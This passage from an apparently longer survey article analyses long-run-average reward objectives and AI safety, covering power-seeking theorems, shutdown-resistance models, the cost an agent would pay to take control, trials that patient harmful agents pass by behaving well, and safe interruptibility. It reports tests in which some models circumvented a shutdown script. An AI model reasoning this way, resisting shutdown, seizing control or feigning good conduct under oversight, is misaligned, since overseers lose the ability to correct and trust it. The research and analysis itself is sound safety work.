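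Their agent asks for help whenever its situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent now intends to take. This works only if similar situations call for similar actions and the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Under these and some more technical assumptions, both the average regret per period and the share of periods in which the agent asks for help approach zero, even in environments with traps and infinitely many states.

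Convergence can be extremely slow. If a situation takes $n$ numbers to describe, the guaranteed bound on average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many periods when $n = 1$, and $10^{22}$ times as many when $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that giving the agent data in advance could improve the bounds considerably. By the limit-average criterion, the agent matches its mentor in both cases, because its average shortfall tends to zero.

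## Power, shutdown and harm when only the long run counts

A limit-average agent that understands its environment avoids permanent losses and disregards temporary ones. This looks dangerous if the temporary losses fall on people. The argument that such an agent would do harm has three premises:

1. The agent ranks plans by their long-run average reward.
2. Some course of action that harms people for a finite time leads to a higher long-run average than any harmless course.
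3. The agent can find that course and carry it out.

If all three are true, the agent takes the harmful course, however large the finite loss along the way. The same is true of an overtaking agent, which accepts any finite loss in exchange for a higher average.

### Testing the premises

Ranking plans by their long-run average is an idealization, and whether any real system does it is an empirical question. The other two premises can fail even for an agent that does rank plans this way.

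Harm often fails to raise a limit-average agent's long-run average, because a slower, harmless plan can reach the same average. Suppose a mining agent could permanently increase its output by digging under a village. It could drive the residents out now, or it could buy each house when the owner moves away, which takes 200 years. Both plans have the same long-run average, so a limit-average agent is indifferent between them. An overtaking agent counts the 200 years of lower output, so it drives the residents out unless its reward gives enough weight to the residents. A limit-average agent strictly prefers harm only if every harmless plan, however slow, has a lower long-run average. But when it is indifferent, it may still choose the harmful plan.

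The agent's chance of success also matters, because failure can be permanent. Suppose an agent averages 100 per period and would average 101 if it seized control of a power plant. If it fails, people switch it off forever and its average falls to 0. It attempts the seizure only if its chance of success is above 100/101, or about 99 percent, so even a 1 percent risk of permanent shutdown deters it. If failure led only to a fine or some other finite loss, however large, and then a return to 100 per period, any chance of success would be enough for it to try.

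### When the reward omits people, and when it measures their welfare

The argument depends on what the reward measures. If a steel mill's agent is rewarded only for tons of steel, harm to people does not itself lower its reward in any period. Discounting does not change this. An agent that cares only about the present period would still poison a river if doing so produced one more ton today. Patience matters because a more patient agent will undertake harmful projects that last longer and require giving up more steel now for more later.

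Suppose the reward is human welfare and the designers have measured it correctly. If people live at a steady level of 10 per year, a limit-average or overtaking agent would still put them through a century at −100 to raise the level to 10.001 forever. Total welfare would then take about 11 million years to catch up with what it would have been otherwise. This is a more extreme form of Arrow's complaint about excessive saving, since the people who suffer are not the ones who gain.

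The two agents differ if the century of misery brings no lasting gain. An overtaking agent refuses it, while a limit-average agent is indifferent.

Both agents are much more careful about permanent harm. They would reject the plan if it also carried more than about a 1 in 10,000 risk of human extinction, with welfare at 0 from then on. An agent that measures welfare correctly but looks only at the long run would therefore carefully protect humanity's survival, but it might treat any particular generation terribly.

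Engineers can also choose a reward that makes the long-run average a measure of safety. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the average-reward criterion to compute safe policies for systems subject to chance, without the artificial discount factors of earlier methods. If the reward is 1 in every period until the system first leaves its safe states and 0 afterward, the expected long-run average is the probability that the system never leaves them. A reward of 1 for each safe period would not work as well, because any finite number of dangerous periods would leave the average unchanged.

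### Why more reward functions favor staying on

The examples so far assume that a harmful course of action serves the agent's objective. AI safety researchers have tried to show that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources or their own survival. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn part of this idea into theorems about MDPs. They hold the states and transitions fixed and vary the rewards. To decide what "most" reward functions favor, they take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the rearranged versions favor each option.

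Suppose a robot can end up in one of three states and stay there forever: switched off, working in a mine or working in a port. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so a limit-average robot avoids shutdown in the other four. With nine places to work instead of two, it would avoid shutdown in 90 percent of the arrangements.

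Their general result concerns long-run patterns, meaning the share of time a policy eventually spends in each state. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run patterns the agent can reach. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns $D'$ into part of $D$, and that the patterns in these two sets share no states with any other pattern worth choosing. Then for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor $D$ as favor $D'$.

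The proof pairs up the rearrangements:

1. Take a reward function under which the best average in $D'$ is higher than the best in $D$.
2. Exchange the rewards of the states whose labels were swapped. The agent can now get that higher average in $D$, and $D$ is better.
3. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so each one that favors $D'$ has its own partner that favors $D$.

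If $D$ also contains a useful pattern with no counterpart in $D'$, some reward functions have strictly more rearrangements that favor $D$.

Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown by modeling it as a terminal state, a trap with only one state. Shutdown leaves an agent only one possible long-run pattern, whereas staying on usually leaves it many, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

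They define the power of a state as the best value an agent can achieve from it, averaged over a range of reward functions and adjusted to leave out the reward of the state itself. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, then for a limit-average agent:

- a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one such number;
- a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

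#### Where agents end up, and how they get there

Turner and colleagues point out that their result about average reward shows where agents tend to end up, "but not how they get there." This is because a finite stretch of behavior doesn't change the long-run average. A robot might stay on by persuading its owners to let it, or by burning down the building that houses the switch. If it then works in the port forever, its long-run average is the same either way, so a theorem about long-run averages can't determine which method it uses.

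The result also can't show that the robot avoids a place altogether. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room. Most reward functions favor ending up somewhere else, but the robot may still pass through the middle or stop there for a while. Shutdown is different in their model only because the robot can't come back from it. A temporary pause is not a terminal state, so the result does not imply that the robot would avoid one.

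Indifference to finite stretches also affects whether an agent keeps its options open. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a more powerful state but is optimal with probability only 1/3, because in the other cases it is a detour. They calculate this probability for discount factors approaching 1, so a detour still lowers the agent's return. A detour doesn't change the long-run average reward of a pure limit-average agent, so going to the more powerful state is always among its best choices.

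Later accounts sometimes overstate the result of Turner and colleagues, who don't claim to have proved that advanced AI systems will seek power. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, cites them for the claim that almost every reward function favors avoiding shutdown, with exceptions that have probability zero. But in the example with the mine and the port, a third of the arrangements favor shutdown.

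### How much an agent gives up to control a shutdown button

Even an impatient agent can resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal discounting agent will not shut itself down if continuing has a strictly higher value. Patience affects how much the agent will give up to keep running.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about agents that can influence a button that turns them off. The first shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that useful agents will often have one of these preferences. The third addresses the objection that interfering with the button takes time and resources.

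It describes the agent's success in each period by a number, its utility, and has five conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- The agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utilities in the same periods and the same time of shutdown.
- The agent can compare any two options.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, it prefers $A$ to $C$.
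- The agent is patient. It would give up some utility $e$ early on for a large enough gain later, and it would refuse an extra $e$ early on if the later loss were large enough.

The proof compares a history $R$, in which the agent keeps running, with a history $S$, which is the same until someone presses the button. Let $R^+$ be $R$ with $e$ less utility early on and a gain after the time $S$ ends that outweighs the early loss. Let $R^-$ be $R$ with $e$ more utility early on and a loss after that time that outweighs the early gain. Patience means that the agent prefers $R^+$ to $R$, and $R$ to $R^-$.

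1. If the agent likes $R$ at least as much as $S$, it prefers $R^+$ to $S$. It is willing to lose $e$ early on to avoid shutdown and receive the later utility.
2. If the agent likes $S$ at least as much as $R$, it prefers $S$ to $R^-$. It is willing to forgo an extra $e$ early on to bring about shutdown.
3. The agent can compare any two options, so at least one of these cases applies.

The more patient the agent is, the larger the $e$ it will give up to secure a later gain or avoid a later loss of a given size.

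Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should prefer discovering 101 facts in the second period to discovering 50 in the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first period and running for one more period without discovering anything. It then prefers discovering nothing in the first period and 101 facts in the second to discovering 50 facts in the first and then shutting down. It would give up the 50 facts, and the resources needed to find them, to prevent people from shutting it down a period earlier.

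#### The limiting case

The Third Theorem does not directly apply to a limit-average agent, because that agent fails the patience condition. It is indifferent between 50 facts now and 101 in the next period. Yet it meets Thornley's definition of a perfectly patient agent, one that does not care about the order in which utilities arrive.

Thornley notes that the losses and gains in the proof may extend over many periods. If the gain lasts forever, the reasoning also applies to a limit-average agent. Suppose shutdown yields 0 in every later period and staying on yields an average of $g$. If $g$ is positive, the agent prefers staying on forever to shutdown, and subtracting any finite amount from its early rewards doesn't change that preference. If $g$ is negative, it will give up any finite amount of reward to cause shutdown.

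The table shows how many facts three agents would give up now to avoid immediate shutdown, depending on what they gain by it.

| Gain from avoiding shutdown now | Discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Overtaking | Limit-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 facts next period, then shutdown | just under 100 | just under 101 | indifferent at any price |
| 1 fact per period for 1,000 periods, then shutdown | about 99 | just under 1,000 | indifferent at any price |
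| 1 fact per period forever | just under 99 | no limit | no limit |

A limit-average agent cares whether it is ever shut down, but not when. If it is certain that people will eventually turn it off, it has no reason to use resources to delay the shutdown, but no reason to save them either.

Thornley has been exploring one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, which is to drop the condition that the agent can compare any two options. An overtaking agent can't compare some reward streams, but this does not make it accept shutdown. It still prefers a stream that yields 1 per period to a stream of zeros, because the difference in total reward keeps growing.

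Thornley's approach instead requires an agent to have no preference between histories of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and to choose each possible episode length with equal probability. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such agents waste opportunities. An agent that can extend an episode from two steps to five still chooses the shorter one half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer one.

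#### When people might press the button at any time

Saklakov models an agent that earns 1 per period and faces a fixed chance $p$ of shutdown in each one. The agent can take control at a one-time cost $C$, which removes the risk forever. It does so if $C$ is below

$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)} .$$

The first term is the value of running undisturbed from the next period on, and the second is the value of accepting the risk. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period:

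| Discount factor | Highest cost the agent will pay |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | would not take control even for free |
| 0.99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | about 908 |
| 0.9999 | about 9,900 |

The most reward a discounting agent will give up to avoid shutdown grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A limit-average agent will give up any finite amount, because a fixed chance of shutdown in every period makes shutdown certain eventually, and the agent's average reward is then 0.

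Saklakov assumes that the attempt to take control always succeeds. If the attempt could fail and lead to immediate shutdown, a limit-average agent that is certain to be shut down eventually would still try with a one-in-a-million chance of success, because it has no long-run average to lose. But if the chance that people will ever shut it down is only 1 percent, it tries only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. The agent is therefore far more willing to risk an attempt when permanent shutdown is nearly certain than when it is unlikely.

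According to Saklakov, an aligned agent whose objective includes people's interests would not take control, because its reward function penalizes confrontation very heavily. He models the penalty either as a huge one-time loss or as very low rewards in every period after the agent takes over. The two can be equivalent for a discounting agent, but only the lasting penalty deters a limit-average agent.

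#### What a request to shut down tells the agent

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also replies to Thornley's First Theorem. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once people ask. A request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also value complying for its own sake.

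The reply also applies to the Third Theorem, since an agent that prefers shutdown after a request has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent it. But the reply is weaker for a limit-average agent. If its reward includes people's welfare, the agent would expect a lower average when warned that continued operation would cause permanent harm, but not when warned of a century of harm. Valuing obedience helps only if a single act of disobedience lowers the agent's reward forever.

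### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with discount factors close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither their theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to support fears of a catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

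An objective that depends only on the long run makes some of these steps easier. Suppose people use 1 percent of the resources that an agent could turn into reward. Taking that share would raise the agent's average by about 1 percent forever, which would outweigh the reward lost in a struggle of any finite length. Thorstad's doubt about how far an agent would go therefore has less force here. The example assumes that the agent's reward keeps rising with its resources. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each period in which a museum stays open gains nothing from the last 1 percent, unless the people who use it might someday close the museum.

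Other values can restrain a limit-average agent from doing lasting harm. If its reward gives enough weight to human freedom, it will not disempower people permanently. But it would be indifferent to ruling them for a century and then restoring their freedom, provided the long-run outcome was as good.

Thorstad also points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people may even reduce an agent's options, because it leaves fewer others to interact with.

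#### Does counting reward functions predict anything?

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the method of counting. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the robot that chose between the mine and the port had 98 such states instead of one shutdown state, 98 percent of the possible arrangements would put the highest reward in Dreamland. The same kind of counting that predicted resistance to shutdown would then predict that the robot will choose Dreamland.

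If we accept that prediction, designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. We could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what the agent prefers, so the large number of states outside shutdown is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown. Thorstad makes this argument about Turner and colleagues' results for discounting agents, but it also applies to their results for average reward, because both depend on counting states.

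Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on rearrangements of it. He would help an old lady across the street. Most rearrangements of his values would favor robbing, blackmailing or murdering her instead, but that does not make him likely to do so. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

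These objections are strong against the prediction that an agent with an unknown objective will probably resist shutdown, but they don't apply to a limit-average agent that gets a higher long-run average reward by staying on. That agent would accept any finite loss of reward to avoid shutdown. This follows from its own objective, without counting how many possible objectives favor staying on.

### Optimal agents and trained ones

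The theorems about average reward concern exactly optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. They extend the approach to other decision makers, including ones that learn from experience and ones that choose at random.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, note that many reward functions may fit an agent's behavior in training equally well. They assume that the agent learns one of these at random and then meets a new situation, where one action leads to shutdown and the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so for each reward function that favors shutdown, there are others that give the high reward to another state instead.

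If the agent could keep returning to $n$ such states and its discount factor is high enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent. The number of states that qualify rises as the discount factor approaches 1.

In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, and no reward is negative. A limit-average agent would therefore avoid shutdown if it could keep returning to a state with a positive reward, however large the one-time reward for shutting down.

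Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of a goal among their simplifying assumptions, and Thorstad criticizes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. People who have never seen an unattended albino snake still know not to steal one, because they have learned not to steal other property. Thorstad argues that current AI systems generalize similarly, so a system that has learned to honor shutdown requests in familiar situations will probably honor them in new ones. This is a good reason to reject equal probabilities, but only if training includes relevant experience. Thorstad agrees that more experience with shutdown requests during training could improve safety.

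He also discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a list of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2 percent. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen.

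These tests show that some models would evade shutdown to finish an assigned task. They are not evidence that the models care about the endless future, because the task was a short list of problems, and a system that cared only about the next answer could have behaved the same way.

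## Trial periods, pauses and endless postponement

A limit-average agent loses nothing by waiting, as long as the wait ends. It therefore has no reason to mind if people test it for a year or stop it for a week. The same indifference can keep the agent from ever starting on something it wants.

### What a trial period reveals

Suppose people watch a new agent for a fixed time before giving it more freedom. They think there is a 10 percent chance that it has harmful long-run aims. By Bayes's rule, good conduct changes the odds as follows:

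$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{good})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

The odds start at 1 to 9. If both kinds of agent are certain to behave well during the trial, the last fraction is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however long the trial lasts.

A harmful agent has a reason to behave well during a trial if passing brings it a lasting gain. Suppose good conduct reduces its reward by 1 unit per period during the trial, and passing raises its reward by 1 unit per period forever after that. Limit-average and overtaking agents accept this sacrifice however long the trial is. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 accepts it for at most 68 periods, so a trial of 100 periods would expose that agent.

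A trial can therefore screen out impatient harmful agents but not patient ones. Suppose half of the harmful agents discount at this rate and the other half do not discount at all. After 100 periods of good conduct, the chance that the agent is harmful falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, and it stays there even after a million periods.

Patience is only one reason two agents might pass the same test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if two hypotheses about an agent predict the same behavior in every situation a finite test covers, no result of that test can favor either one. In one example, an agent must cross a bridge over lava, and blue guardrails mark the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts. An agent that merely follows guardrails passes as easily as one that recognizes lava, and the guardrail follower has no hidden aims.

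Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently an agent can act during a test and afterward. The limit depends on how much information the agent's observations carry about which situation it is in. If they carry none, the agent must act the same way in both. If they carry 0.005 nats (complete certainty would be 0.69), the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A trial with an announced end date gives the agent complete certainty, so the limit doesn't restrict how differently it can act once the trial ends.

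#### Why indifference is not a motive

The argument so far needs more than indifference. If the result of the trial has no later effect, a harmful limit-average agent has no reason to behave well or badly during it. If it chose by tossing a coin each period, it would pass a ten-period trial with probability 1/1,024, and passing would lower the chance that the agent is harmful from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 9,200. An overtaking agent would not be indifferent, because it counts the reward it gives up during the trial. It would misbehave at once unless good conduct led to greater reward later.

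Good conduct during a trial is uninformative about a limit-average agent only if something makes the agent choose it, such as a lasting benefit from passing or a habit left over from training. Bad conduct is informative either way. If a harmless agent would never do a certain thing, an agent that does it even once is not harmless.

The argument also doesn't apply to other kinds of evidence. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of having harmful aims, and a tool that examines agents' internal workings flags 80 percent of harmful agents and 10 percent of harmless ones. A flag raises the chance of harmful aims to 47 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 2.4 percent. The trial doesn't weaken this evidence. Santos-Grueiro thinks internal evidence might overcome the limits of behavioral tests, but notes that researchers have not yet established which internal features indicate robust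 alignment.

Knowing how engineers trained the agent can also change the starting odds, though not always reassuringly. The online post *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that is rewarded for each day's stamps but cares only about blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other colors and scores badly, whereas if it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it may collect every color for now so that training does not change its aims. Training that selects for high scores could therefore favor the longer-term aim, much as a trial screens out impatient agents. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

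A long clean record is therefore no substitute for knowing an agent's aims if the agent might be this patient. But oversight that never ends can work without revealing those aims. If misconduct at any date would almost certainly lead to permanent shutdown, even a limit-average agent with harmful aims has a reason to behave well at every date.

### Pauses that end and stops that do not

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 per period while it runs and 0 while it is off. Rewards are never negative, so 0 is the worst possible average. The table shows what the agent loses from three kinds of interruption.

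| Interruption | Limit-average: fall in average | Overtaking: total loss | Discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of 100 periods, sure to end | 0 | 1,000 | 634 |
| The same pause, with a 1% chance of never ending | 0.1 | grows without bound | 638 |
| Permanent stop | 10 | grows without bound | 1,000 |

A limit-average agent would give up no reward to avoid the first pause, and an overtaking agent would give up at most 1,000. But if the pause has a probability $p$ of never ending, as in the second row, the limit-average agent's expected average falls from 10 to $10(1-p)$. The overtaking agent's expected loss after $T$ periods is $1{,}000(1-p) + 10pT$, which for $p$ = 1 percent is 990 plus 0.1 per period. Either agent would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid this risk, even if $p$ were one in a billion. The risk matters little to the discounting agent, because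 it already gives little weight to periods after the pause. The two patient agents are an extreme case of the link between patience and interference with shutdown in Thornley's Third Theorem.

An agent may still tolerate a pause that could become permanent if resisting is also risky. As with an attempt to take control, a limit-average agent has a reason to resist only if resisting is less likely than the pause to end in permanent shutdown, and the length of the pause doesn't matter. An overtaking agent follows the same rule, but if the two risks are equal, it compares the finite losses from pausing and resisting.

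A guarantee that every pause will end would therefore make a limit-average agent much easier to stop. But people often pause a system to decide whether to restart it. If they find a serious fault in three pauses out of ten and never restart the system in those cases, $p$ is 0.3, and the agent expects to lose 30 percent of its average. People probably can't give this guarantee for the pauses that matter most for safety.

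Even a pause that is sure to end can have lasting effects. People may use it to give the agent a different objective, which may be as bad as a permanent stop when judged by the agent's present objective. Even a short pause can also make the agent miss an opportunity that never returns, such as the last chance to keep a fish stock from collapsing.

Pauses that recur forever add up to an infinite amount of time. If people switch the agent off for one hour in every twenty-four, its average reward falls from 10 to about 9.58. The agent has no reason to resist any single pause, but it would give up any finite amount of reward to prevent the whole series.

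*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. An agent's indifference to finite delay helps only with pausing, and only if the pause is sure to end. The document advises developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that they work whatever the agent prefers.

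Indifference also falls short of cooperation. Thorstad cites a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction, should tolerate shutdown and tend to repair safety measures that break. A limit-average agent that is indifferent to a pause has no reason to repair a broken pause button.

### Learners that people can interrupt

Researchers have also tried to make agents tolerate interruptions by changing how they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, carrying boxes in earns it only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors. In other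 settings, the same kind of learning could lead an agent to disable its off switch.

Their remedy is to temporarily replace the agent's behavior with a separate "interruption policy", such as standing still, instead of treating the interruption as an event in the agent's environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

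Some common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, already meet this definition. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next. An interruption doesn't change which choice is best, so the estimates still approach the right values. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, instead uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

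Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a model with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 0.9 per period. Moving to the second gives 1 per period, but people can interrupt the agent there and force it to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent using Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa update its estimates with the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

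These agents discount, so their tolerance has nothing to do with finite-stretch indifference. They still count the reward they lose during a pause, but they do not learn to predict the next one. The guarantee also has several limits:

- The results for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa assume a finite, fully reachable MDP, which has no traps.
- The agent must sometimes ignore the button early on, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the guarantee to an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. In their proof, a press of the button still fails about 7 percent of the time after a million steps.
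- An agent that assumes nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to disable the button, but no reason to protect it if some useful action would break it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand without trying to prevent the shutdown. A robot that assumes it will never be interrupted would not prepare. A limit-average agent also has no reason to prepare for any single night, unless unfinished work would do lasting damage. An overtaking agent would prepare to avoid losses from the interruption, but those losses also give it a reason to prevent the shutdown.

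*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once, where interrupting one agent also changes what the others experience. Langlois and Everitt introduced the modified-action MDP, which separates the action an agent selects from the action carried out. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) treats that model as the closest match to its problem, in which someone temporarily overrides the navigation system of an uncrewed aircraft.

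### Putting things off forever

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 per period until it flips a switch and 1 per period from then on. Its long-run average is 1 whether it flips the switch in period 5 or period 5 million. At every date, delaying the flip by one more period leaves the average unchanged. But if the agent delays forever, its average is 0.

An overtaking agent avoids this mistake. Each period of delay permanently lowers its running total by 1, so it flips the switch at once. But it can have no optimal policy when waiting increases the reward. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any time, worth $(k-1)/k$ if it acts in period $k$. Waiting one more period always raises the total, so an overtaking agent has no best time to act. A limit-average agent is indifferent between acting in any period and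 never acting, because a single reward doesn't affect its average. A discounting agent acts in period 4 if its discount factor is 0.9 and in period 32 if it is 0.999.

In this example, an agent that knows it will live for $m$ periods waits until period $m$ to act. As $m$ grows, the agent acts later, and in the limit it never acts and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Short-sighted planning can have the same result. An agent that always looks two periods ahead prefers to wait now and act in the next period, but when that period comes, it prefers to wait again.

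Hutter sums up the problem as "immortal agents are lazy". In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he illustrates it with an agent that can take $s^2$ days of holiday after $s$ consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday brings a reward of 1, and work brings none. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100, while one with 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If the agent plans for an ever longer life, it never stops working to take its holiday.

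Working forever is not optimal under the limit average, since it has a long-run average of 0. An agent could instead work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. It would have rested on 87.5 percent of days after ten rounds and 98.5 percent after a hundred, and its long-run average would be 1, the highest possible. The mistaken conclusion that it should work forever comes from finding the best first step for each finite lifetime and then letting the lifetime grow.

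#### The procrastination paradox

A similar failure can occur when an agent relies on its own future reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It reasons as follows:

1. If I don't press the button now, I will face the same choice in the next period.
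2. I will then either press it or have found a good argument that it will get pressed later anyway.
3. The button gets pressed in both cases, so I can wait.

The argument for waiting depends on the agent pressing the button later, but the same argument applies in every period, so the agent never presses it.

Fallenstein and Soares study agents that change their own programs only if they can prove that the change is safe. Step 2 works only if such an agent trusts proofs that its future self will find in the same formal system. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Without that trust, the agent presses the button, but it also can't justify many obviously safe changes to itself.

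*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reproduces the failure without formal proofs. Its agents consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what they and their successors will do. The oracle can report without contradiction that someone will certainly press the button, even though nobody ever does.

Discounting offers a partial solution because it gives the far future so little weight. An agent can then check most of a plan's value over a finite stretch, and a promise to act someday is worth less the further off the date is. A comment on the post points out a drawback. A discounting agent would think it almost as good for a wonderful civilization to last a very long time and then die out as for it to last forever, while a limit-average agent would consider the extinction a total loss.

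Another commenter doubts that a task could be passed on forever in real life. If there is a known last day, someone has to press the button by then. But a machine with a limit-average objective could still put off useful work for as long as it runs.

#### Judging whole plans

An agent can avoid endless postponement by comparing complete plans instead of single delays. In the switch example, "flip the switch in period $k$" has an average of 1 for every $k$, and "never flip it" has an average of 0, so the agent rejects never flipping it. Any one delay leaves the average unchanged because it changes only finitely many rewards. An endless series of delays changes infinitely many, so it can lower the average even though no single delay does.

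The agent must also carry out the plan it chose. If it chooses again in every period, it can keep picking a later date, and none of these choices looks worse than another. A stationary policy prevents this. The situation before the flip is always the same, so an agent that doesn't randomize must flip the switch at once or never, and flipping it is better. An agent that randomizes could flip the switch with a fixed probability in each period. A probability of one in a million still gives an average of 1, although the expected wait is a million periods.

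A limit-average agent may postpone a harmful project forever, but nobody can rely on that, because any start date is equally good for the agent. Nobody can rely on it to begin useful work either. Designers could make it act promptly by having it break ties in favor of the larger running total. It would then flip the switch immediately, but it would also count a pause of 100 periods as a loss of 1,000 and so have a reason to avoid the pause.

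## Whether trained systems have such objectives

Limit-average and overtaking agents are ideal optimizers, so the arguments about them apply to a real system only if it ranks plans in roughly the same way. Engineers build programs that maximize average reward, and those programs are a natural place to start looking for such a system.

### How programs learn to maximize average reward

If the best gain $g$ is the same from every state, a program can find an optimal policy by solving one equation per state:

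$$v(s) + g = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $v(s)$ is the relative value of $s$. The relative value measures how much more total reward the agent expects if it starts in $s$ instead of in a reference state, whose value is 0.

In the fishery described earlier, suppose the fleet cannot fish hard at a low stock, so the stock never collapses. Light fishing earns 5, 3 or 1 per period at a high, medium or low stock, and resting earns nothing but raises the stock by one level. The best gain is 5, and the relative values of a high, medium and low stock are 0, −5 and −10. A fleet that starts with a low stock ends up 10 behind one that starts with a high stock, because it has to rest for two periods, giving up 5 in each.

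A learning program does not know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. It keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and adjusts that estimate after every step. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, review many algorithms of this kind, most of which are variants of one rule:

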